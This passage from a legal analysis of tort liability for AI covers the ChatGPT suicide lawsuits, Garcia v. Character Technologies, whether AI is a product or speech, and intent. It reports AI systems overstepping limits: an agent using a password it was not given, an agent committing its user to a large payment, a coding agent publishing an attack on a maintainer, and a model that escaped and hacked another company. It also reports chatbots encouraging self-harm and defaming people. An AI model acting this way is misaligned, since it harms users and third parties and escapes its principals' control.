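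The tort that best fits the doctor's case is trespass to chattels, the intentional interference with someone's movable property. The California Supreme Court held in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) that unwanted electronic messages count as this tort only if they damage the computer system or impair how it works. The repair bill should satisfy that requirement. Intent is harder to show, since perhaps no one at the chain wanted the agent to use the password. The doctor could claim negligence instead if the court accepted that the agent had damaged property.

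The laboratory's loss is larger than the customer's and the doctor's combined. Even if the laboratory proves that the chain was careless, it may recover nothing, because courts rarely recognise a duty to protect strangers from purely financial loss.

So one malfunction produces four different lawsuits. If everything happened on 1 March 2026, the customer would normally have to sue by March 2027, the patient and the laboratory by March 2028, and the doctor by March 2029. The patient's lawyer would ask how the chain supervised the agent, while the customer's lawyer would ask what anyone at the chain believed about the forgeries. If the evidence showed only carelessness, the patient would probably win but the others might not, in which case they would bear $150,000 of the $350,000 in losses themselves.

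Having many torts is only partly to blame. Four victims would have four claims under any system, and California would probably let them sue together because the claims arise from the same events. But a finding that the chain supervised its agent carelessly would settle much of the patient's claim and leave the main dispute in each of the others open. Under Sugarman's fault division, the first question in all four claims would be whether the chain had behaved unreasonably. A court would then have to explain openly why the laboratory, for example, should get less protection than the patient.

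### What the ChatGPT complaints plead

A lawsuit starts with a complaint, which sets out the alleged facts and lists the causes of action, each called a count. American courts let a claimant plead several counts for the same loss, even contradictory ones, but the claimant can collect for that loss only once. Most people who sue over chatbot injuries make full use of this freedom.

In the best-known example, *Raine v. OpenAI*, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family and helped him plan his death. The *First Amended Complaint*, filed that October by the family's law firm, Edelson, contains seven counts.

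| Count | What the parents allege | What they seek |
|---|---|---|
| Strict product liability, design | ChatGPT was less safe than consumers would expect, and its risks outweighed its benefits | Adam's own losses before he died, and punitive damages |
| Strict product liability, warnings | OpenAI failed to warn of dangers that it knew of or could have known of | The same |
| Negligence, design | A reasonable company would have kept firmer safeguards | The same |
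| Negligence, warnings | A reasonable company would have warned users and parents | The same |
| Unfair Competition Law, a California statute | OpenAI's business practices were unlawful, unfair and misleading | A refund of Adam's subscription, and a court order requiring changes such as age verification |
| Wrongful death | OpenAI's wrongful acts caused the death | The parents' own losses, such as his companionship and the funeral costs |
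| Survival action | Adam could have brought these claims if he had lived | Adam's own losses, and punitive damages |

The parents bring seven counts but make far fewer than seven separate accusations. Both design counts rely heavily on one decision. According to the complaint, OpenAI originally had ChatGPT refuse to discuss self-harm, but in May 2024 it replaced that rule with an instruction never to "change or quit the conversation". The parents call the result a defective design in one count and a careless design in another. The warning counts overlap in the same way. This fits Sugarman's observation that what is called strict liability for design and warnings is mostly negligence. The last two counts allege no further misconduct, since they concern whose losses the parents can claim.

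Other claimants have largely copied this list. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge granted a request to bring cases from different counties under one judge. The order, in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), created Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431 and covers twelve cases from four counties. The request covered eight of them, including *Raine*, and all eight plead the four product and negligence counts and a claim under the Unfair Competition Law.

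Lawyers then add counts to suit the facts. Four of the eight cases also allege negligence per se, which treats the breach of a safety law as evidence of carelessness. The law here is California's ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organisation that brings many of these cases, bases a similar claim on manslaughter in one of the four, *Shamblin*. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) counts nine causes of action in *Shamblin*.

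Complaints from 2026 show the same habit:

| Suit | Counts added to the usual claims about design, warnings and unfair competition |
|---|---|
| *Doe*, April | Negligent entrustment |
| *Hebert*, May | Intentional infliction of emotional distress |
| *Carrier*, June | Wrongful death; survival action |
| *Lines*, June | Negligence based on California's business code; negligent undertaking |

*Doe* is the closest of these to the pharmacy incident because the claimant, a stalking victim, says someone else's use of the chatbot harmed her. Her *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) begins with negligent entrustment, the tort of giving something dangerous to a person who is likely to misuse it. Tech Observer reported the six counts in *Hebert*. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) has the same seven counts as *Raine*. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI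 Complaint* (2026) ends with negligent undertaking, which covers people who take on a protective task and perform it carelessly.

In October 2026 Tech Justice Law announced three more suits, on behalf of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide, and of Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who say that ChatGPT caused them to develop psychosis. Between them, the suits claim product liability, negligence, wrongful death, manslaughter, encouraging suicide and invasion of privacy (Tech Justice Law, 2026). The privacy claim adds a dignitary tort to cases that are otherwise about physical and psychological injury.

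People who sue over false statements plead far fewer claims than people who bring product suits. *Tracker of Tort Lawsuits v. AI companies* (2025), kept by the AI litigation website ChatGPT Is Eating the World, gives the counts in each case it found. At the start of November 2025, it listed six product suits, with an average of ten counts each, and six defamation suits. Five of the defamation suits contained only a defamation claim. A business brought the sixth and added a consumer-protection claim and some variants of defamation.

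Pleading several torts at once is therefore mainly an option for people with bodily or psychological injuries, because several torts cover those. The hypothetical patient could file a complaint much like the Raines', but the customer would have only one count and little recourse if it failed.

### How many suits there are

On 7 November 2025, the tracker ChatGPT Is Eating the World counted 19 AI tort suits, of which 13 were product suits and six were for defamation. This is the best starting point from a tracker that counts AI tort suits separately, but it is more than a year old and now far too low. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Tracking Tech-Related Litigation* (2026) describes a newer tracker, which mixes AI cases with antitrust, copyright and social media cases.

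Adding later suits to the 19 gives a minimum of 62. Four of the cases in the California proceeding are newer than the tracker's total, as are the four 2026 suits in the table above. ChatGPT Is Eating the World has also reported a suit against Google over the death of a man who used its Gemini chatbot. In September 2026, according to The Guardian (2026), victims of a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, filed 30 suits alleging that ChatGPT induced the attacker to carry it out. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reported that Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four suits in October, the three it announced and one for a man named James Gates.

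The figure counts all suits filed, including several that have since ended, and almost half of them concern a single shooting. It excludes suits by governments. Nine states had sued OpenAI by mid-October 2026, mostly over misleading claims of safety. California sued in November, and its attorney general called the company a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Public nuisance is a tort that protects rights the whole community shares, such as public health.

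### What pleading everything costs

The first drawback is that extra counts take time, mainly for legal argument, since OpenAI can challenge each one separately and a jury needs instructions on every count that survives. Lawyers for seven of the families and users in the California proceeding estimated that preparing eight cases for trial would take depositions, or formal interviews under oath, of at least 20 company employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses. They were arguing for coordination, so they had a reason to make the cases sound complicated. Most of this work would be necessary even with a single count, because the same engineers would have to explain the same design decisions.

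Coordination saves some of that effort but also causes delay. When the Superior Court of California granted the request, it paused all twelve cases, and barred further argument about whether the claims were legally valid, until a new judge took over. OpenAI had supported coordination, while the Raines, who had filed first, had opposed it. In late August 2026, a year after the Raines sued, Ryan, Baptista and Lee (2026) wrote in *AI Litigation Roundup* that they did not expect decisive rulings on AI product claims until towards the end of the year.

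Courts may also contradict one another. The lawyers who asked for coordination gave this as a reason, because appeal courts had hardly begun to deal with chatbot injuries. One judge can keep the California cases consistent, but has no power over the similar suits families have brought in Florida, Colorado, Texas and New York. Bernard and Hendrix add that nine state courts will consider many of the same government claims in parallel. Och (2026), in *Negligence & AI*, expects claimants to shop for favourable courts as a result. Even within a single case, a jury could find that a chatbot's design was not defective but that the company had designed it negligently, and the judge would then have to decide whether both findings could stand.

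A long list of counts also pressures defendants to settle. A company may defeat five counts and still face a jury on the sixth, with punitive damages at stake. Its insurance may not cover the full award. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) describes the largest AI companies as struggling to buy as much cover as they want. Character.AI, a chatbot company, and Google have settled several suits since January 2026, according to Ryan and colleagues. The number of counts may have had little influence on those settlements, since few companies would want a jury to hear about a child's death. But a settlement produces no ruling, so the next claimant has to plead the full list of counts again.

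### Why claimants do it anyway

Plaintiffs plead several torts mainly because nobody knows which counts will survive. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) points out that it is unclear whether strict products liability covers language models, because courts have usually treated software as a service. A federal judge in Florida let such claims go ahead in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* in 2025, but other judges are free to disagree. A family that pleaded only strict liability could lose its whole case if the court decided that a language model isn't a product, whereas a negligence claim doesn't require a product.

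California generally allows one lawsuit per injury, so someone who loses on products liability can't sue later for negligence over the same harm. The rule sensibly protects defendants from facing the same accusation repeatedly, but it also gives lawyers a strong reason to include every claim they can defend, since leaving one out is risky and adding it takes only a few pages.

Different counts also lead to different remedies. In *Raine*, the parents seek changes to ChatGPT only under the Unfair Competition Law count, and only the wrongful death count covers their own loss. Negligence counts also make the defendant's insurance more likely to pay. Claimants spread their risk across defendants as well. Och notes that they don't have to identify the responsible company at the start. They can sue the developer, the deployer and others, then use the exchange of evidence before trial to find out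 who controlled what. For this reason, the invented patient would probably sue both the pharmacy chain and the model company.

The advocacy groups in the Platkin LLP complaint instead relied on the Unfair Competition Law alone. They avoided the differences between torts because they wanted a court order rather than compensation. The law allows court orders and refunds but not damages, so the pharmacy's victims could not use it to recover their $350,000.

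## Deciding whether an AI system is a product, a service or speech

If the patient in the pharmacy incident sued the model company over a defective product, the company would probably ask the judge to dismiss that claim, arguing that a language model isn't a product. American defendants can do this before the two sides exchange evidence. The judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether the law allows the claim. So the two sides usually start arguing about whether an AI system is a product, a service or speech long before anyone examines how it worked.

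If an AI system is a product, the claimant has to show a defect and can sue any business in the chain of supply. If it is a service, like the work of a doctor or an accountant, the claimant normally has to prove negligence. If the harm came from speech, the company can argue that the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech, blocks the claim. The company may also argue that the words were someone else's, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal statute from 1996, protects online services from liability for content that other people supply.

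The same object can fall into more than one category. A cookbook is a product if a loose staple in it cuts a reader, but if a recipe makes the reader ill, courts usually treat the recipe as ideas and do not apply products liability. A chatbot is much harder to separate into product and speech because its words are most of what the user gets.

### The ruling in Garcia

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he downloaded Character.AI, an app for chatting with AI characters, in April 2023. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he was addicted to it within a couple of months. He talked mostly to characters based on *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were sexual. He withdrew from his family and left his school basketball team. A therapist who didn't know about the app blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took his phone away. He found it a few days later, exchanged final messages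 with one of the characters and died by suicide.

Garcia sued Character Technologies, which made the app, along with its two founders and Google. The defendants asked the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss her claims. Judge Anne Conway dismissed only one in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the first major ruling on whether a chatbot of this kind is a product.

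| Claim | Result | Judge's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Strict product liability, design | Allowed | The app is a product as far as the claim concerns its design |
| Failure to warn | Allowed | Garcia said a warning would have led her to stop her son using the app, and she did not have to show that she usually heeds warnings |
| Negligence | Allowed | Releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control |
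| Negligence per se, based on a Florida law against sexual exploitation of children online | Allowed | Neither side had properly argued whether the chats counted as simulated sexual activity |
| Deceptive and unfair trade practices | Allowed | Characters insisted that they were real people, and Sewell allegedly believed them |
| Unjust enrichment | Allowed | The companies received fees and personal data, and it was too early to say that access to the app was fair payment |
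| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Dismissed | There was no physical contact, and the conduct was not directed at Garcia or done in her presence |

Tech Policy Press also lists claims for wrongful death, Sewell's own losses and the loss of his companionship. These went ahead with the rest.

To decide whether the app was a product, Conway started from section 402A, which Florida follows. It gives examples of products, such as a car and a chair, but doesn't define the term. Courts have generally refused to treat words and ideas as products, so she separated Garcia's complaints about content from those about design. Garcia objected to what the characters had said about sex and suicide. She also objected that the app didn't check users' ages, had no way to report problems, didn't let users block indecent content and gave its characters human mannerisms. Conway held that the app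 was a product for the complaints about design, and reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

This is a sensible compromise, but it is hard to separate a chatbot's design from its words. The human mannerisms were partly words, such as characters stuttering and typing "Uhm". If those count as design, it is hard to see why characters telling a boy that they loved him does not. Almost any harmful sentence from a chatbot results from some choice about training or safeguards, so a good lawyer can usually turn a complaint about words into a complaint about design.

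Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app. Conway still let Garcia pursue it as the maker of a component, because Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to the app and supplied computing services that it needed to run. Conway wrote that merely making similar technology publicly available would not make Google a component maker. She also let Garcia argue that Google had knowingly helped Character Technologies distribute a defective product. That claim requires actual knowledge, and the evidence of that knowledge was that Google's researchers had studied the dangers of an earlier model that the founders had built at Google.

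The dismissed claim illustrates Sugarman and Boucher's complaint about dignitary torts. Florida courts typically require offensive physical contact to find conduct outrageous, and everything here happened through a screen. The same facts were enough for negligence, which doesn't require physical contact.

Conway decided only what Garcia could try to prove. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains that defendants in federal court have no automatic right to appeal at this stage. Garcia and the companies settled before trial. Goldman predicted in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the ruling would encourage more suits, which it may well have done, but warned that early wins like this one might give claimants false hope.

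### Freedom of speech and Section 230

Character Technologies had argued that the First Amendment barred the whole case. Courthouse News reported that the company compared the suit to earlier ones blaming suicides on Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution" and on the game Dungeons & Dragons. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* describes a large body of precedent for the company's position, in which courts dismissed negligence and product claims against media and technology companies over harmful speech.

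A chatbot has no constitutional rights, so the company relied on its users' right to receive speech. Conway accepted that it could do this, just as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of young men barred from buying its beer. But she thought the company had only listed things that resembled a chatbot, such as video games, without explaining how they were alike. Video games are protected because they communicate ideas through plot, dialogue and characters.

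She also relied on an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about social media. When a platform's owner writes an algorithm to remove posts supporting a certain view, the algorithm carries out a human decision about what to exclude. If the owner asks an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and lets it determine what counts as hateful, perhaps no human has made such a decision. Conway thought Character.AI was closer to the second situation and was "not prepared to hold" that its output was speech at that stage, though she could have changed her mind later in the case.

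FIRE, a free-speech organisation, criticised this reasoning in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025). It argued that developers make expressive choices when they train and fine-tune a model, and that the model's output transmits their expression. TLPC, a University of Colorado law clinic that supported Garcia, argued instead that a model generates text by statistical methods, without human intent, and that copyright law already excludes work that no human created.

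Both arguments focus on who produced the words, but users have an interest in reading them whoever produced them. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain the case against a tax is worse off if the company blocks the answer for fear of lawsuits. I therefore expect courts to protect some chatbot output eventually. That would not rule out every claim, since defamation law already makes people pay for some kinds of speech.

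Section 230 best protects companies that host what others write. In September 2026, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*, a federal judge in California held that Section 230 barred claims that Google had falsely advertised its app store as safe while letting in cryptocurrency scams, but allowed the claimants to rewrite their complaint. Other people had made the scam apps, whereas a chatbot's developer supplies the model that composes the answer. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reported that courts had rejected the defence for chatbots, though Conway's order doesn't discuss it. The defence is more plausible when an AI search tool repeats a false claim almost word for word from someone's website.

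Arguing that a chatbot's output is the company's own expression, as FIRE does, makes it harder for the company to also argue that someone else supplied the content. Relying on users' rights instead, as Character Technologies did, avoids this problem.

### Where courts disagree

The coordinated California cases against OpenAI could produce a more influential ruling than *Garcia*. But as of 1 December 2026, the families were still learning whether the law could hold the company responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco*.

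For now, the closest guidance comes from cases about other software, and those cases conflict. In 2023 two California judges, one federal and one state, considered similar claims that social media platforms had harmed young users. The federal judge asked whether each feature of the platforms was more like a physical object or an idea, and let product claims proceed over features such as endless feeds. The state judge held that the platforms were not products, partly because a product is static and each user's experience of a platform is different. Courts have been more willing to call the ride-hailing app Lyft a product. A Florida trial court did so in 2022, in a suit by someone hit by a driver whom the app had allegedly distracted, and a Missouri appeal court did so in 2025.

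The state judge's reasoning works against the families suing OpenAI, because ChatGPT's answers vary even more from user to user than a social media feed does. But other trial judges are free to reject that reasoning, and the state judge still let negligence claims continue.

### Sharkey's argument for calling AI a product

In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, proposes that courts ask whether the reasons for products liability, above all mass production and the risk of widespread harm, apply to software. She thinks this should replace the question of whether software resembles a physical object. The law has adapted to new technology before, she points out. After cars became common, courts let injured people sue a manufacturer they had never bought anything from. When factories replaced craftsmen, courts introduced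 strict liability for defective goods.

Sharkey's best example of the present confusion is a case about a book on mushrooms. Readers became severely ill after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, but a federal appeal court refused to apply products liability because the book consisted of ideas. The court distinguished earlier cases that had treated aeronautical charts as products. An AI system has since put someone in hospital by misidentifying a mushroom, and Sharkey asks whether its answer was more like the chart or the book.

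Under her approach, the standard versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini look like products, because their makers sell the same underlying system to everyone. A model that a developer has fine-tuned on one law firm's files to imitate the firm's work looks more like a service. Courts already draw this line in cases that don't involve AI. An Ohio court held that a one-of-a-kind swimming pool was not a product, because the builder couldn't spread the cost of accidents over many sales.

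Sharkey also expects product liability claims to produce information about risks. Drug companies keep studying their drugs after approval partly because patients can sue over side effects that the companies should have found and disclosed. AI developers would have a similar reason to monitor their systems after release. That monitoring would be useful while regulators know little about the risks.

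Mass production is a better test of whether something is a product than physical form, but it can't be the only test. A bestselling mushroom guide is also mass-produced, and an error in it could lead many readers to eat poisonous mushrooms. Courts protect its publisher because they worry that liability would hinder the circulation of ideas. They would have to decide whether that worry extends to a chatbot.

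### Ramakrishnan's objections

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan is open to calling AI systems products but argues that negligence should be the main basis for liability. Products liability applies only when a business sells or otherwise commercially distributes something, and an AI model can cause harm without being sold or distributed that way.

Suppose a developer guards a dangerous model so poorly that an employee steals it and uses it to kill people. The developer hasn't sold anything, so there is no products liability claim. The same is true if the developer lends the model to an outside tester without checking the tester's security. If a developer lets anyone download a model and has no commercial motive for doing so, products liability almost certainly doesn't apply either.

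A company's internal use of its own models creates another gap in product liability. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer uses an unreleased model to promote its chatbots on message boards. The model encourages the delusions of a man about his brother, and the man then attacks the brother. The brother can sue for negligence but has no product liability claim, because the developer never distributed the model. Ramakrishnan notes that an internally deployed model has already escaped and hacked into another company, so harm from internal use is a practical concern.

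Courts could extend products liability to AI systems released for free, but liability would then reach everyone in the chain of supply. A hobbyist who put a downloaded model into a free app could be liable for a flaw that only the model's developer could have been expected to find.

Ramakrishnan's other objections are about what juries would focus on. Under California's standard instructions for one type of design claim, jurors consider the cost and feasibility of a safer design. But developers don't design a model's behaviour in detail. They train the model and then find out what it does, so the real complaint may be that they tested it too little or that their staff ignored signs of misuse. Under a negligence instruction, jurors would consider that conduct directly. Sharkey has argued elsewhere that claimants can use such conduct as evidence in a product case. Ramakrishnan agrees, but thinks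 the focus on design would distort its significance.

Pleading negligence as well doesn't fully solve this. In *Lambert v. General Motors* (1998), a California appeal court held that a jury could not find a car's design free of defects and also find that the manufacturer had designed it negligently. If a jury concentrated on the finished AI system and found nothing wrong with it, both claims might therefore fail.

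Products liability also developed to protect consumers, and some courts still judge a product by what its buyers would expect. After someone turned fertiliser into a bomb, a federal appeal court rejected a victim's claim against the manufacturer. One reason was that the fertiliser was no less safe than a farmer would expect, and the victim's own expectations didn't count. AI developers face similar conflicts between users and everyone else. Training an openly released model to refuse to help make a pandemic virus would protect the public but make the model less useful to honest biologists. Ramakrishnan observes that European law arguably avoids this bias towards buyers, because it asks what safety "a person is entitled to expect".

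The gaps in coverage are the strongest of these objections, but they are a reason to bring negligence claims alongside product claims, as claimants already do. The worry about jurors is plausible, though Ramakrishnan supports it with jury instructions and cases rather than evidence of how jurors behave. Product claims can also have an advantage over negligence, because under the same California instructions, once the claimant shows that the design caused the harm, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

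### Classifying the pharmacy agent

The pharmacy agent could be a product, a service and speech at once. In a claim by the patient who received the wrong dose, the language model looks like a product because its developer sells the same model to many businesses. But the California Supreme Court held in *Murphy v. E.R. Squibb & Sons* (1985) that a pharmacy filling a prescription is mainly providing a service, so strict products liability doesn't apply to it. If the chain built the agent for its own use, it hasn't distributed the agent either. The patient would then have to prove negligence against the chain, possibly within the shorter deadline for suing health care providers.

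Claimants sometimes prefer to describe AI as a service. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that in October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy alleged that ChatGPT had in effect practised medicine without a licence when it drew up a schedule for reducing her medication. The allegation invites comparison with the care a doctor would have taken.

The customer's defamation claim doesn't depend on whether the agent is a product. Section 230 probably wouldn't protect the chain, because no outsider supplied the accusation. The agent's use of the doctor's password is easier to classify as conduct, because the harm came from entering and damaging the records system, not from any message.

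### One flaw in three settings

Suppose a developer sells one model for three purposes, and the model sometimes confuses fifteen with fifty. In each case below, the mistake injures someone.

| Use | What goes wrong | Likely classification |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | It tells a user to take 50 milligrams of a drug instead of 15 | The answer may be speech, but the app's design may be a product |
| Coding tool | It writes a program that runs a factory's conveyor belt at 50 metres a minute instead of 15 | Unclear, because the tool is mass-produced but the program is made for one factory |
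| Car component | A driver asks for 15 miles an hour and the car speeds up to 50 | A product, with the model as a component |

The injured driver has the simplest claim. The chatbot user would have to argue, as Garcia did, that the problem lay in the app's design, perhaps because it didn't check doses against a reliable source. The factory worker's lawyer would have to explain why a program written to order is part of a mass-produced tool. Yet in all three cases the developer made the same mistake and could have found it with the same test.

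There are good reasons to treat the cases somewhat differently. A chatbot user has time to check the dose with a pharmacist, while the driver may have only seconds to react. But a court could take that into account when deciding what precautions were reasonable, without first deciding whether the model is a product, a service or speech.

Sugarman's complaint applies to the dispute over whether an AI system is a product or a service. His fault division would cover both, so the distinction would matter mainly for manufacturing defects. Even under current law, it matters less than the amount of argument suggests, because claims about design and warnings are so close to negligence. In practice, it mainly affects which companies the claimant can sue and what each side has to prove.

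The speech label is different because it stands for a concern about free speech, which Sugarman would keep among his policy defences. Under his scheme, the developer would still have to explain why making it pay for a wrong dose would endanger free speech, and the fact that the dose appeared in a sentence would not be enough.

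## Applying torts that require intent or knowledge

Even after a court has decided whether an AI system is a product, a service or speech, the claimant has to prove the elements of a particular tort, and many torts depend on what the wrongdoer intended or knew. Suppose a salesman at a car dealership tells a buyer that a van has never been in an accident, although he knows from the repair records that it has. This is deceit, and the dealer is liable for its employee's lie. Now suppose an AI sales agent with access to those records sends the buyer the same false statement. The law doesn't treat the agent as having a state of mind, and nobody on the dealer's staff saw the message. The buyer relied on the statement and lost just as much money, but can't show that anyone knew it was false.

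This buyer can probably sue for breach of contract instead, but someone who has no contract with the company can't. If a hospital robot lifts a visitor who has told it not to, there may be no battery, because no human intended the contact. There may also be no trespass if a delivery drone selects the wrong garden to land in. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to become increasingly capable of acts that would be illegal if a person did them.

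Intent is easier to establish in some cases. A person who tells an AI system to send lies intends the lies, and the system is only a tool. Practical certainty also counts as intent, so a hospital that keeps using a robot after watching it grab everyone who passes can't deny that it intended the next contact. But courts rarely treat statistical knowledge as intent. A railway knows that some passengers will be hurt this year, yet it doesn't intend their injuries. Similarly, a developer whose chatbot answers millions of questions a day can be sure that some answers will defame somebody, without knowing whom or how.

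### Reasonable care in place of intent

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that courts should stop looking for a state of mind that AI lacks. They point out that courts already deal with companies and associations, which have no single mind. In those cases, a court can either ascribe an intention to the defendant or ignore intention and ask whether the conduct met an objective standard such as reasonable care.

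Ayres and Balkin would use both methods for AI. Where necessary, courts would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a human defendant would be liable only for acting purposely, knowingly or recklessly, the people who design, maintain and use an AI program would have to take reasonable care.

Ayres and Balkin argue that the law requires proof of a guilty state of mind mainly to protect human freedom. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, for example, the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must show that someone accused of making online threats was at least reckless, meaning aware of a substantial risk that others would take the messages as threats of violence. Without that requirement, people might censor themselves to be safe. Ayres and Balkin think this reason doesn't apply to AI, because a program has no liberty to protect and can't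 be scared into silence.

However, liability can deter the company behind the program. If a developer had to pay for every careless falsehood about a politician, it might make its chatbot refuse to discuss politicians, and readers would lose useful answers. Ayres and Balkin reply that the First Amendment generally gives speech the same protection whether a court starts from the speaker's rights or the listener's. But this seems to count against their proposal. A senator who sues a newspaper has to prove actual malice, meaning that the newspaper knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. If listeners' rights lead to the same standard, a senator who sues over a chatbot's answer should have to prove actual malice too.

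The two methods can also produce opposite results. In the van case, if the court presumes that the sales agent intended to deceive and holds the dealer responsible, the buyer wins however carefully the dealer tested the agent. If the court asks only whether the dealer took reasonable care, a careful dealer wins. Ayres and Balkin say that people should generally not be able to reduce their duty by replacing a human agent with an AI agent. Only ascribed intent satisfies that principle here, because even a careful dealer is liable for a human salesman's lie.

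The reasonable-care method resembles Sugarman's fault division but applies only to AI. It would in effect turn deceit and trespass into negligence when a program committed the act, but not when a person did. A buyer defrauded by email, for example, might not know at first whether a person or a program wrote the message, and would have to find out before knowing what to prove.

In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose that courts use a list of factors to decide, for one legal purpose at a time, whether to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional. The law firm Jones Walker explains that they separate legal status, which they would reserve for human beings and entities that the law designates as persons, from attribution, the question of who answers for an act. Under their approach, a court could treat a break-in by an AI agent as intentional when deciding trespass without also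 treating it as malicious when deciding punitive damages. The drawback is that companies and victims would face uncertainty until courts had applied the factors to each tort.

### Treating the agent as an employee

For the torts in this section, vicarious liability works only in combination with something like Ayres and Balkin's first method. Vicarious liability can make a blameless employer pay even for an employee's intentional torts, and by analogy a company that uses an AI agent would pay for what the agent does. But an employer is liable only if the employee committed a tort, and an AI agent can't commit deceit unless someone ascribes knowledge to it.

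Ramakrishnan further objects that vicarious liability is limited in scope and would distort the law. The limits are clearest for a model that anyone can download, because its developer doesn't direct the work that strangers give it and so is hardly its employer. Ramakrishnan also identifies a "baseline problem" in deciding whether an AI system was negligent. Courts compare a careless employee with a reasonable person in the same job. They could compare an AI system that reads X-rays with an average radiologist or with other AI systems, and the same mistake might be acceptable by one comparison and careless by the other.

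The last objection is what Ramakrishnan calls the "remedial black-hole problem" of artificial agents, which arises, for example, when an agent abandons its task. If a delivery driver leaves the route to burgle a house, the employer usually doesn't have to pay, but the victim can still sue the driver. If an AI agent does something equally remote from its task, the victim can't sue the agent. Courts could solve this by holding the company liable for everything its agent does, but that would be stricter than the rule for human employees. Ramakrishnan would widen negligence instead.

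### Sorting cases by who controlled the plan

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, tries to find the point at which an agent departed from what its user had authorised. Yao borrows from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who explains intentional action by how it fits into a person's plans. Yao claims only that AI systems behave enough like partners for people to trust them as such, not that they share plans with people in the full sense. A court would read the log of the interaction and look for the step where the agent left the agreed plan, instead of asking what the user secretly wanted or what the neural network "decided".

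| Interaction | Example | Law that Yao would apply |
|---|---|---|
| A person controls each step | An ordinary search query | The usual rules on defective products and warnings |
| An agent works out how to achieve a person's goal | An agent asked to arrange meetings at a conference | The test for independent contractors, which depends on who controlled the method of work |
| A person carries out an AI system's advice | The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, who filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented | Professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation |
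| An agent changes course without checking with anyone | A companion chatbot that drifts into encouraging self-harm | The rules on employees who abandon their task, and strict products liability |

The conference example really happened to a man named Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. The organisers threatened to bar him when he said he couldn't pay, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao considers the crucial question to be whether a large payment was ever part of the plan or the agent chose that route without presenting it to Heyneman.

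One incident can also change type partway through. In February 2026 a volunteer software maintainer reported that a coding agent published a personal attack on him after he rejected its contribution. The agent's operator had reportedly told it to find bugs, suggest fixes and write a blog, and hadn't read the post. The operator authorised blogging in general, but publishing an attack on a named person without checking fits Yao's description of drift.

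This is a useful way to divide responsibility between a user and a developer, but it is less useful to the person under attack. To win a defamation claim, that person has to show what somebody believed, or should have found out, about whether the post was true, and a log of the agent's steps may contain no evidence of this. The operator or the developer will usually hold the log, so the victim may have to sue before seeing it.

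### California's ban on blaming the AI

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by saying that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still raise other defences and present evidence about causation, about whether it could have foreseen the harm and about the fault of other people.

AB 316 also doesn't create a new tort or remove an element from an old one. In California the car dealer couldn't escape liability by arguing that the sales agent wrote the false sentence by itself. But the buyer would still have to prove that somebody knew the sentence was false, and the dealer could still argue that the buyer hadn't proved it. Both arguments rest on no human having chosen the words, so courts may have to decide how to distinguish them. The statute probably matters more in negligence,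 where a company might otherwise have argued that its agent's independent choice came between its own carelessness and the injury.

### The defamation cases

Defamation is the best test of these ideas because courts have begun to decide cases, and because the fault required depends on who is suing. A private person generally has to prove at least negligence about the truth, while a public figure has to prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence.

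Mark Walters, a radio host known for defending gun rights, sued OpenAI over an answer that ChatGPT gave to a journalist. The journalist had asked for a summary of a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, and ChatGPT wrongly replied that the suit accused Walters of embezzling the foundation's money. According to the ABA Journal, the journalist found within about an hour and a half that this was untrue and never published it.

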